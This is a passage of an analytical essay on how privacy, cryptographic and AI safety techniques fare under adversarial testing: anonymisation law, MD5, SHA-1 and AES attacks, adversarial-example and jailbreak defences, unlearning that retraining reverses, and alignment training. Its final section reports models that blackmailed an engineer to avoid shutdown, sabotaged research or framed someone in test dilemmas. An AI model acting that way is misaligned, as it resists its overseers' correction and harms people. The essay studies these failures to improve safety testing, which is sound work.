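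At a trial in June 2002, Sweeney explained her method step by step. The judge feared that her testimony could serve as an "instruction book" and sealed that part of it. She says this barred her from publishing the method. The next day, the judge ordered the department to release the records to the newspaper. He did not think that someone with less knowledge and experience would be as successful as Sweeney, so he concluded that the records did not reasonably tend to identify anyone.

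In *Southern Illinoisan v. Department of Public Health* (2004), the Appellate Court of Illinois upheld the order. The judges accepted that Sweeney had identified the patients, but said the department had not shown how many other people could do the same. They asked whether there were "two people in the entire state of Illinois" who could repeat her results, or two thousand. Sweeney had first picked a factor that matched far too many medical records, then noticed her mistake and chosen a better one, which the judges took as a sign of how much skill the work required. RCFP's *Cancer registry data must be released* (2006) reported that the state supreme court unanimously agreed in February 2006 that the department must release the data.

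The judge sealed the testimony because he thought other people could follow Sweeney's method, but he released the records because he thought they could not match her results. Both beliefs can be true if the method was hard to invent but easy to copy. In that case, the children's privacy depended on nobody else inventing it. The seal also made the appeal judges' question harder to answer, because other researchers could not study the method to see how much skill it took.

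Under the state's freedom of information law, an agency that withholds records must prove that it is entitled to. The department called only one expert, and the judges pointed out that it could have called other people who had identified the patients, or presented evidence of how common the necessary skills were. This burden of proof meant that whoever warned of a risk also had to measure it. Even a good estimate from 2002 would not have lasted, because the number of people who can carry out an attack grows as tools improve. AI agents have since identified people from their online posts for a few dollars per person.

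Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro made a similar argument in their 2014 defence of anonymisation. They played down the published attacks because they came from "the highly specialized field of computer science". Narayanan and Felten replied that the world had tens of millions of software developers, and that most anonymised datasets could be attacked with programming and basic statistics. Ohm had likewise argued that people who had taken a database course could match two tables in Microsoft Excel or Access. He had previously criticised others for basing policy on fears of rare, very powerful computer users, and he accepted that his own claim needed a high standard of proof.

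### What data holders gained

Ohm wrote that nearly every privacy law gave a "get-out-of-jail-free card" to anyone who anonymised data. A company that did so could keep the data indefinitely and share it with other firms and among its own departments, while telling customers that their privacy was safe.

Companies that rely on anonymisation still have a financial reason to hope that it works. In *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald advises organisations subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that the simplest way to manage the burden of compliance is to handle less personal data, and calls anonymisation "a crucial tool" for this. This is sound legal advice, and a company can follow it in good faith and still have that incentive.

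The American rules may also have discouraged data holders from testing their own data. Safe Harbor does not cover a hospital that knows someone could identify a patient, so a hospital that hired an expert to attack its data might lose an exemption it would have kept by never checking. Some organisations, including HHS and the organisers of the Heritage Health Prize, paid for attacks anyway, so any such incentive was not overwhelming.

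Consultants also had a stake in anonymisation, as the interests declared by El Emam's team show. Ohm predicted that companies with an interest in "the cheap, easy promises of anonymization" would try to persuade others to keep believing in it. The critics stood to gain as well, because successful attacks made their reputations. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

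### When nobody reports harm

Defenders of anonymisation often pointed out that hardly anyone could name a person harmed by re-identification. How much this proves depends on whether victims would find out. Suppose an employer buys a state's hospital file, finds a job applicant's record and hires someone else because of it. The applicant receives an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect that the file was involved.

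Employers may well have wanted such information. Sweeney cites a 1996 survey of large American companies in which a third of the 84 respondents said they used employees' medical records in decisions about hiring, firing and promotion. She does not vouch for the survey, and although it is evidence of a motive, it does not show that any company obtained those records by re-identifying anonymised data.

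If victims rarely trace harm to the data, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Suppose 100 people have been harmed and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tracing the harm to the data and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports anything is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so silence is almost as likely as it would be if nobody had been harmed. If each victim instead had a 1 in 10 chance of reporting, the chance of silence would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and silence would be strong evidence that far fewer than 100 people had been harmed. Card fraud is closer to the second case because victims can see it on their statements.

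The known attacks are also unrepresentative of the ones people worry about. As Ohm pointed out, journalists and academics carried out the best-known attacks, and their professional ethics limited the damage. They could attack only data they could obtain, whereas someone with access to private data might re-identify people and tell nobody.

Ohm's argument does not show that anyone has done this, and it is consistent with either a great deal of hidden harm or none. He predicted that the harm would accumulate, because each successful match gives an attacker more information to use in the next.

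### Who changed their minds, and when

Some computer scientists and geneticists had changed their approach before lawyers took up the question. Ohm brought the research to lawyers. He presented drafts of his article at law schools and a conference of privacy scholars, and published it in 2010.

Ohm explained re-identification research in terms lawyers could follow, without reporting a new attack, and showed which laws depended on the assumption the research had undermined. He described his article as the first to bring this research comprehensively into legal scholarship. A few legal scholars had written about statistical databases, and some law students had discussed the AOL and Netflix cases. The tracker theorem and the Weld case were already old by then, so lawyers had mainly lacked an explanation of the evidence.

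In August 2009, before Ohm's article appeared, El Emam objected that Ohm had drawn broad conclusions from badly anonymised data. Ohm replied in the published version that people with doctorates had handled AOL's release, that senior managers had approved it, and that Netflix had boasted of altering its data. If organisations like these could fail, he argued, the thousands of IT workers with no training in anonymisation would probably do worse.

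Narayanan and Felten credit Ohm's article with starting a debate in law and policy circles. Over the next four years, Jane Yakowitz, Daniel Barth-Jones, and Cavoukian and Castro published defences of anonymisation. Ohm had expected resistance from lawyers and executives who would concede that anonymisation was weaker than they had thought but hope that small changes would be enough. He predicted that it would take "maybe five, maybe more" years for most privacy experts to lose faith in it. He also wanted lawmakers to re-examine every privacy law, but they mostly made small changes.

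The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already acted over Netflix's data, and Sweeney attributes that action to Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack. In April 2012 Felten asked on the FTC's technology blog whether hashing makes data anonymous. He and Narayanan later cited that post when they called simple hashing flawed. Yet New York City still relied on hashing in its taxi records about two years after the post, so the people who prepared the file had either not seen or not believed such warnings.

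In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European national privacy regulators, published an opinion with three criteria for judging whether data is anonymous. Two years later the EU adopted the GDPR to replace its 1995 directive, and lawmakers kept the exemption for anonymous data.

### The law in 2026

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about *pseudonymised* data, in which codes typically replace names and someone keeps the key. The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of their comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte without having told them that it would. Some complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor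 (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions and found that the SRB had broken the rules.

In *EDPS v SRB*, summarised in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. If the recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal for the sender. But the SRB could not use this as a defence, because its duty to tell people who would receive their data arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

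Under the ruling, the legal answer depends on a threat model, meaning who holds the data and what they can find out. The ruling also gives companies a reason to make sure that whoever receives the data cannot identify anyone.

EU regulators proposed limits on such arrangements in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which updates the 2014 opinion. The public could comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). Under the draft, if a retailer sends customer records to an agency that works on its behalf, the data is personal for both as long as the retailer can identify the customers. If a hospital sends records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. Even if it couldn't, the records count as personal data if the institute is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who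 might be able to.

The draft also revises the three criteria. Each corresponds to a kind of attack that researchers had already demonstrated:

| Criterion | Data is likely to pass if | Earlier example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Hilary, the only white woman born in 1965 in the hospital table |
| No Linkage | Nobody has recorded the same or related information about the person elsewhere | Netflix subscribers who had also rated films on IMDb |
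| No Inference | Nobody can use it to learn something specific and meaningful about one person | The 35-year-old man in a group of patients who all had cancer |

A data holder can test for inference by removing one person's record, anonymising the data again and checking whether a reader could still draw the same conclusion about that person. If so, the conclusion comes from facts about the population and does not count. The EDPB gives the example of someone who reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. Differential privacy relies on the same comparison between data with and without one person's record. Data that fails one of the criteria may still be anonymous, but the holder must then investigate whether anyone could really be singled out.

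The EDPB rejects several arguments that defenders of anonymisation had used. It warns data holders not to assume that nobody would want to identify people, because motives are hard to assess and can change. A contract that forbids re-identification may supplement technical protection but does not count as a legal ban. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Under that rule, Hilary's row alone could bring the whole hospital table under the GDPR, whereas HIPAA, as Ohm reads it, would exempt the table.

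The EDPB is more lenient about old data. It acknowledges that the risk of re-identification usually grows, and it lists developments in AI among its reasons for updating the 2014 opinion. If the risk becomes significant, the data becomes personal again and the holder is responsible for how it is used. But the EDPB describes regular reassessment only as good practice, and it does not expect holders who judged a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion to repeat the assessment.

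Lawmakers may also change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under one of these reforms, data would not necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission wanted to reform the treatment of pseudonymised data and take account of the court's rulings. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, and the EDPS said it was "not in line with the Court's case law".

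National governments also disagreed. Tar (2026) reported in August, in *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*, that Germany and Sweden wanted to exempt information held by an organisation that cannot identify the person concerned, while Portugal wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data. The governments announced a joint position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the definition could still change.

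Both sides assume there will be an exemption, but they disagree about how far it should reach. The American exemption under HIPAA also remains.

Officials have changed how they describe anonymisation more than they have changed its legal effect. The EDPB now states that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but need not be zero. Like HHS, it has given up the guarantee and kept the weaker claim that anonymisation lowers the risk. But data that meets the standard still falls outside the law entirely, as it did when people believed the guarantee. This can be reasonable if the remaining risk is tiny and someone continues to check it, but the rules do little to ensure that anyone does.

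### Six candidate warning signs

Someone following this history as it happened could have noticed several reasons for doubt without understanding the mathematics. The reasons listed below come from a single case, chosen because its outcome is known, so they cannot show how often such signs precede a failure. Finding that out would also require looking for the same signs in the histories of techniques that held up.

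Some of the signs are also weak evidence on their own. Critics who are wrong have trouble publishing too, and any useful technique will attract revenue and be written into law. It is more informative to find that a technique has been tested only against old attacks, because that reveals a specific gap in the evidence. Even then, the right response is to test the technique harder before deciding that it has failed.

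- People in one field ignore attacks that people in another field already know, as the designers of New Zealand's medical database did with trackers.
- Testers repeat past attacks, as the US government's team did when it tested Safe Harbor.
- Each repair answers only the last attack, as l-diversity did for k-anonymity.
- People take silence as a sign of safety, even where victims could not trace the harm.
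- Rules or revenue depend on the technique, so companies stand to lose a great deal if regulators stop accepting it.
- Critics struggle to publish, whether or not anyone doubts that their attacks work.

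## How two cryptographic techniques fared under attack

Three cryptographic techniques with long public records provide a test of the six warning signs. Researchers broke two of them, the widely used hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, while the third, the cipher AES, has withstood attacks since 1998.

### Forged fingerprints

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. MD5, which the American cryptographer Ron Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128 binary digits. SHA-1, which the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the US government published in 1995, produces 160. Electronic signature programs sign only a document's fingerprint. If a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, known as a *collision*, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

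Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding one should be infeasible. Hashing files at random takes about 2^64 attempts to find a collision for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1, in each case roughly the square root of the number of possible fingerprints. Cryptographers count any method that needs clearly fewer attempts as a break, even if it requires more computing power than anyone has.

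In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a flaw in the step that MD5 repeats for each block of a file. Three years later Hans Dobbertin produced a collision in that step, but only from a starting value that MD5 doesn't use, so he could not use it to forge anything. He advised against using MD5 in new signature systems. Many companies continued to use it.

In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced real MD5 collisions, which had taken them about an hour to find on a large computer. The colliding inputs looked like random data, so someone defending MD5 could still doubt that a criminal could use them.

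Seven researchers settled that doubt in December 2008 by forging a web certificate, the electronic document that a browser checks to confirm that a site is genuine. They targeted RapidSSL, a company that still signed certificates with MD5. First they predicted the serial number and time that RapidSSL would put on an ordinary certificate. Then they used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to construct a second certificate with the same fingerprint, which would allow its holder to vouch for any website. When they bought the ordinary certificate, RapidSSL's signature on it was also valid for the forgery. The researchers gave the forgery an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it, and RapidSSL's owner quickly stopped using MD5.

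In 2012 security researchers found that Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East, carried a Microsoft signature forged with an MD5 collision. Its makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

SHA-1 lasted longer. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed 2^69 attempts, about 2,000 times fewer than random search but still too many to run. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint after about 2^63 computations.

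| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First published warning | 1993 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Major browsers and Windows had stopped trusting it in web certificates | 2014 | 2017 |
| Years from warning to that point | 21 | 12 |

MD5 and SHA-1 both stayed in use after researchers found weaknesses in them. In 2024 researchers used an MD5 collision to attack RADIUS, a protocol that many networks still use to check logins. NIST has told users of SHA-1 to replace it by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

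The warnings about SHA-1 included cost estimates, which helped people act before anyone forged a certificate. In 2015 some certificate companies proposed issuing SHA-1 certificates for an extra year. They withdrew the proposal after Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. But the payment company Worldpay got an exception in 2016 because thousands of its card terminals could not use anything newer.

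### A cipher chosen by its rivals' attacks

AES is a *cipher*, which scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. It encrypts 128 binary digits at a time by repeating the same round of operations 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the key. The shortest key has 128 binary digits, so an attacker who tries every key faces 2^128 possibilities. A break is any method of finding the key with less work than trying every one.

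NIST invited designs for a new encryption standard in 1997 and accepted fifteen the following year. The competitors had a strong incentive to attack one another's designs. Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, MAGENTA, at a conference, and a group that included designers of two rival ciphers worked out how to break it at the same conference. In 2000, members of one of those rival teams published attacks on Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The attacks worked on a weakened version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds. NIST still chose Rijndael, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

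Daemen and Rijmen designed AES to resist *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that occur more often than chance. They proved that any path a difference can take through four rounds passes through at least 25 of the cipher's small substitution tables. Each table turns a given difference into the next one on the path with a probability of at most 2^−6, so the difference follows the whole path with a probability of at most 2^−150. As there are only 2^128 possible inputs, an attacker can't collect enough pairs to detect the pattern. The proof covers single paths, not every attack. But differential methods broke MD5 and SHA-1, and most attacks on ciphers are variations on them, according to Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*.

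Later attacks on the full cipher have gained very little. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found an attack on the version with the longest key that takes about 2^100 steps, but the attacker needs data encrypted under several keys with a known mathematical relationship, which well-designed systems do not allow. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to about 2^126, which is still far beyond any computer.

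The best measure of AES's safety margin is probably how many rounds an attacker can break with a method much faster than trying every key. That number was seven out of ten in 2000, and *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of code-breaking tests for AI models, still lists seven.

Software that runs AES has a worse record. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered a key from a server by measuring how long it took to encrypt different inputs. Cryptographers don't count this as a break of AES, because their definition of a break covers what the cipher computes, not how long a computer takes to run it.

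### Attacks found with AI

An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the largest recent advance against AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type. Such attacks compute a huge table of intermediate results in advance and then look up values in it. At one stage the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values. The model found a way to label the entries so that all 256 had the same label, so the new attack did not have to guess among them.

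The attacker would still have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choosing. A billion computers, each encrypting a billion inputs a second, would take about 1.3 million years. The cryptographer Matthew Green called the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*).

Aumasson thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. But he designs hash functions, so he has a stake in the matter, and one project that cost about $100,000 is limited evidence. A reputation for strength can also discourage the testing needed to justify it. The model at first gave up, on the grounds that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and had no easy flaws left to find, and it had to be pushed to continue.

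Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, used AI agents to find collisions in a hash function built from seven rounds of AES, one of them in about nine seconds on a laptop. The team included Wang, who had broken MD5. This puts nobody's encrypted data at risk, because an attacker on a hash function can choose every input and there is no secret key to find. The agents also solved a fifteen-year-old public challenge on six rounds of a smaller relative of SHA-3, a newer standard hash function with 24 rounds. For SHA-1, Anthropic reported a gain of less than tenfold, which hardly matters because the function was already broken.

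A later announcement is harder to assess because it did not name the algorithms involved. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the US government did not name the algorithms either.

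AES is probably not among them. The NSA advised listing systems that use public-key algorithms, in which one key is public and another secret, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. AES uses a single shared key. The two companies recommended moving to new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA's set of such standards, as Stern (2026) presented it in March, keeps AES with its longest key, so the move would not fix a flaw in that version of AES. This evidence is indirect, and the details could still change this conclusion.

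### The six signs compared

| Warning sign | MD5 and SHA-1 | AES | Separates failure from survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field ignores attacks that another knows | Yes: companies signed with MD5 long after cryptographers' warnings | Partly: programmers left keys open to timing attacks | Weakly |
| Testers repeat past attacks | No | No | No |
| Each repair answers only the last attack | Largely: both were revisions of earlier functions | No: the cipher has not changed since 2001 | Yes |
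| People take silence as a sign of safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules or revenue depend on the technique | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critics struggle to publish | No | No | No |

The only clear difference between the two is their history of repairs. Rivest designed MD5 to strengthen his own MD4 after others found weaknesses in it, and SHA-1 was a small correction to a function published two years earlier. Researchers had likewise repaired k-anonymity one weakness at a time. AES's designers instead set out to exclude a whole class of attack and proved how far they had succeeded.

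How heavily people relied on a technique did not indicate whether it was secure, since governments and banks relied on AES at least as heavily as on MD5. People also trusted both techniques because no one had reported breaking them, but the lack of reported breaks was better evidence for AES because so many capable people had been trying to break it. The most capable attackers may still keep their methods secret, as those behind Flame did.

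Cryptographers devised and published new attacks in all of these cases, yet MD5 and SHA-1 still failed. Good testing and open publication therefore don't show that a technique is sound, but they make it more likely that people will learn of a flaw early. Anonymisation may have had less of both, which would have let hospital administrators go on trusting it with less public contradiction.

Three cases cannot establish a rule. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six signs appeared in each case, a given sign would have a one in eight chance of being present in both failures (anonymisation and the hash functions) and absent from AES. The chance that at least one of the six would fit that pattern is 1 − (7/8)^6, or about 55%, so the repairs sign could easily fit by luck. AES is also in the comparison because it survived. A fair test would have to select techniques when they were new and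 follow them all.

HAWK, a method for electronic signatures, was entered in another open NIST competition and, like AES, faced expert critics. It passed two rounds of review over two years, but the reviewers missed an attack that halved its effective key length. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours. Green points out that few people have studied the mathematics behind many public-key methods.

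### What counted as a break, and who gained from one

Cryptographers agreed in advance on what would count as failure. An attack that needs 2^69 attempts instead of 2^80 breaks SHA-1, whatever the hash function's designers think of the attacker's motives or the likely harm. Experts on anonymisation had no such agreement. Their two estimates of the risk in the Heritage insurance claims differed fifteenfold, and neither counted as showing that the anonymisation had failed.

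Collisions are also easy to check, since anyone can run the hash function on both files, whereas only the Census Bureau could check its reconstructed records against the real answers. Even in cryptography, attacks that nobody can run are harder to verify. For example, it took Anthropic two researchers and nearly a month to confirm the AES attack that its model had found in a week.

Attackers in cryptography could expect professional rewards. Wang's audience in 2004 gave her a standing ovation, and in 2019 she received China's Future Science Prize, worth $1 million. Latanya Sweeney's work on Governor Weld, by contrast, was rejected more than twenty times. Cryptographers even help others attack their own designs. The Keccak team, whose design became SHA-3, published the challenge that Liu and colleagues' agents solved, and the HAWK team provided a weakened version of its scheme for others to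 attack.

These rewards also affect how the published record should be read. Aumasson notes that most of the thousands of hours spent attacking established ciphers and hash functions produced nothing to publish. The literature on AES therefore understates how much testing the cipher has survived. Successful attacks on anonymisation often went unpublished, so the literature there overstated how well the techniques held up.

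Cryptographers may not be able to count on such openness in future. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their December findings and are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers. That may be safer, but until they publish, outside cryptographers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Replacing the algorithms will also not protect data that adversaries have already copied. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Nobody can recall those copies, just as AOL could not recall its search logs.

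## Experiments on current alignment and safety techniques

AI safety researchers seldom have a definition of failure as clear as the cryptographers', so how much they should trust a technique depends on how hard someone has tested it. Researchers have published tests of four kinds of technique: defences against inputs designed to fool a model, methods for deleting knowledge from it, training it to behave well, and sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside it. All four looked better in early tests than in harder ones, although some recent versions have held up.

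### Defences against adversarial inputs

Changing a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice can cause an image-recognition model to label it as something else. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*, and researchers have proposed many defences against such inputs.

Testers usually look for adversarial examples by calculating the model's *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. By early 2018 many research groups had built models in which this search found few mistakes, and had concluded that the models were robust. That year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, was "teeming with defense methods", according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

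In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) designed attacks tailored to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, and defeated seven. Some defences made the gradient useless without making the model more reliable. A defence could do this by including a step that has no gradient, by adding randomness, or by running so many steps that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The model still got some slightly altered inputs wrong, but the standard search, which follows the gradient, could no longer find them.

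The original developers had used a fixed test, much as the US government's team did with Safe Harbor. Athalye and his co-authors argued that a defence must withstand both known attacks and ones that nobody has yet developed. The two surviving defences had passed a harder test than before, but this did not show that they met that standard.

The correction came quickly. The three researchers posted their paper in February 2018, before the conference met, and another leading conference accepted it that year. People who relied on anonymisation waited much longer for a comparable check.

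The same problem has since turned up in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against *jailbreaks* (prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety training) and *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

Some safeguards have lasted longer. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous material such as help with biological weapons. The company has reported that human testers attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. This is much better evidence than a test against a list of old attacks, because testers can change their approach when an attack fails.

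This evidence still applies only to attackers like those testers. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks, and has now built an automated system to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares the two on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, using bounties that ran between April and September 2026. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

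The bounty results therefore made the classifiers look stronger than they were. Anthropic has given only the tally so far and plans to publish a fuller account. The 24 comparisons also overlap, since they reuse the same eight questions. Even so, the company can now test its safeguards harder than several hundred paid volunteers could, and it can change a classifier that runs on its own servers. But an outside attacker who builds a similar system will be better at attacking the safeguards than any bounty hunter was.

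### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. Developers might use them to remove copyrighted text, private information or instructions for making weapons, without the expense of filtering the training data and retraining the model. If unlearning worked, no jailbreak could extract the removed knowledge, whereas a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains that knowledge and may reveal it when jailbroken.

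Researchers mostly tested unlearning by asking the model about the subject it was meant to forget. A low score might mean that the model had lost the knowledge, or only that it had stopped giving the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to distinguish between the two.

They began with a definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that developers had trained a model and made it unlearn the date in exactly the same way. If the unlearning had truly removed the date, the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) would not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

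I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Differential privacy rests on a similar comparison.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected largely unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and asked about 157 others. Since the 628 gave almost no help with the others, a model that had lost all the facts could only have guessed the answers to those 157.

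The main experiments used Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods. One trained the model to do worse on the text it was meant to forget, another disrupted its internal activity on the subjects to be forgotten, and the third taught it wrong answers. Deeb and Roger focused on versions that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, because a model that has forgotten everything is useless. The first two methods cut accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, and the third cut it less. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy under every method.

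The 88% is a ratio of two test scores, so it isn't quite the share of facts that survived. If the original model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. A model that had lost all the information would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. About 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing has returned, which still means that most of the information was never removed.

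This test is much better at showing that an unlearning method failed than that it worked. If the model can answer again, the method hid the fact, but if it still can't, the fact may be gone or a different attack might have recovered it. Deeb and Roger therefore defined the best unlearning method as the one that lets the strongest possible attack recover the least information, but nobody can try every attack.

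Some researchers test unlearning on invented facts, such as made-up people's birthdays, which they teach the model shortly beforehand. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust on these facts than on facts from the original training, which are the ones developers usually want to remove. A developer who tested only invented birthdays could therefore overestimate how well unlearning removes hazardous knowledge.

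When a hospital deletes patients' names from its records, people can sometimes work out who the patients are from the remaining birth dates and ZIP codes. Unlearning in these experiments achieved less than that deletion, and was more like hiding the column of names in a spreadsheet before sending out the file. Even real removal would leave the same problem of inference. Deeb and Roger's definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, so a developer who removed one step of a dangerous procedure would also need to check whether the model could reconstruct it from the chemistry it still knew.

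Later studies have mostly confirmed their result. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues tested a model on hazardous biology questions. The model answered 64.4% correctly before unlearning, and after unlearning the researchers restored its score to 64.7% without changing any weights. They concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mostly obscured knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) states that studies "continue to expose the fragility" of unlearning.

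One possible reason, according to the survey, is that a common method leaves the model in a state where very small changes to its weights can reverse the unlearning. Researchers have therefore tried to make the unlearning less sensitive to such changes, which seems to help against jailbreaks as well.

*K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for thirteen unlearning methods, divides the field into methods that change the weights and methods that intervene while the model is running. The first kind relies on the assumption that a model's answers to questions are enough to show what information it retains, an assumption Deeb and Roger had undermined. The second kind leaves the weights unchanged, so it may suppress an answer without removing the information behind it.

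Concealment may be good enough for a model that a company runs on its own servers, where outsiders cannot retrain it, though jailbreaks remain a risk. It is much less useful for open-weight models because, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out, anyone who has downloaded one can reverse the unlearning with a little extra training. Like Ohm's release-and-forget data holder, the developer cannot take back what it has released.

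The same paper offers a partial remedy. It argues that earlier methods mainly changed the strongest patterns in the model's internal representation of the forgotten material, and that retraining easily restored these. Its proposed method also changes weaker patterns, and most of those changes survived retraining.

*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports an even clearer success with a model that handles both images and text. After unlearning, the model answered 29.3% of questions about the forgotten visual material correctly. Retraining it on a fifth of that material raised the figure only to 30.6%. But the method's designers ran the test themselves, and more of the knowledge returned as they retrained the model on more of the material.

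*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes three broader tests for models of this type: giving the model helpful context, retraining it on the kind of data it was meant to forget, and retraining it on different but related data. A method that has only been shown to resist retraining on the forgotten material has passed something like the second test, but might still fail the other two.

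### Alignment training

*Alignment training* is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for producing similar ones. Training can cover only a tiny share of the situations the model will encounter, so developers rely on the good behaviour to *generalise*, or carry over, to the rest.

Until about 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude models for good behaviour almost entirely on ordinary conversations, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. The company then tested models in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents that could send emails. In one, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

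Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They chose a model whose original training had finished before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have learned about them from the internet. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training is in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

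| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the first set of dilemmas, every example showed the model refusing to do something very similar to the misconduct in the test, yet the rate of misconduct fell by only a third. Examples in which the model also explained its reasons worked much better. The last set was the least like the test, since the model faced no dilemma itself and took no actions, but training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like examples.

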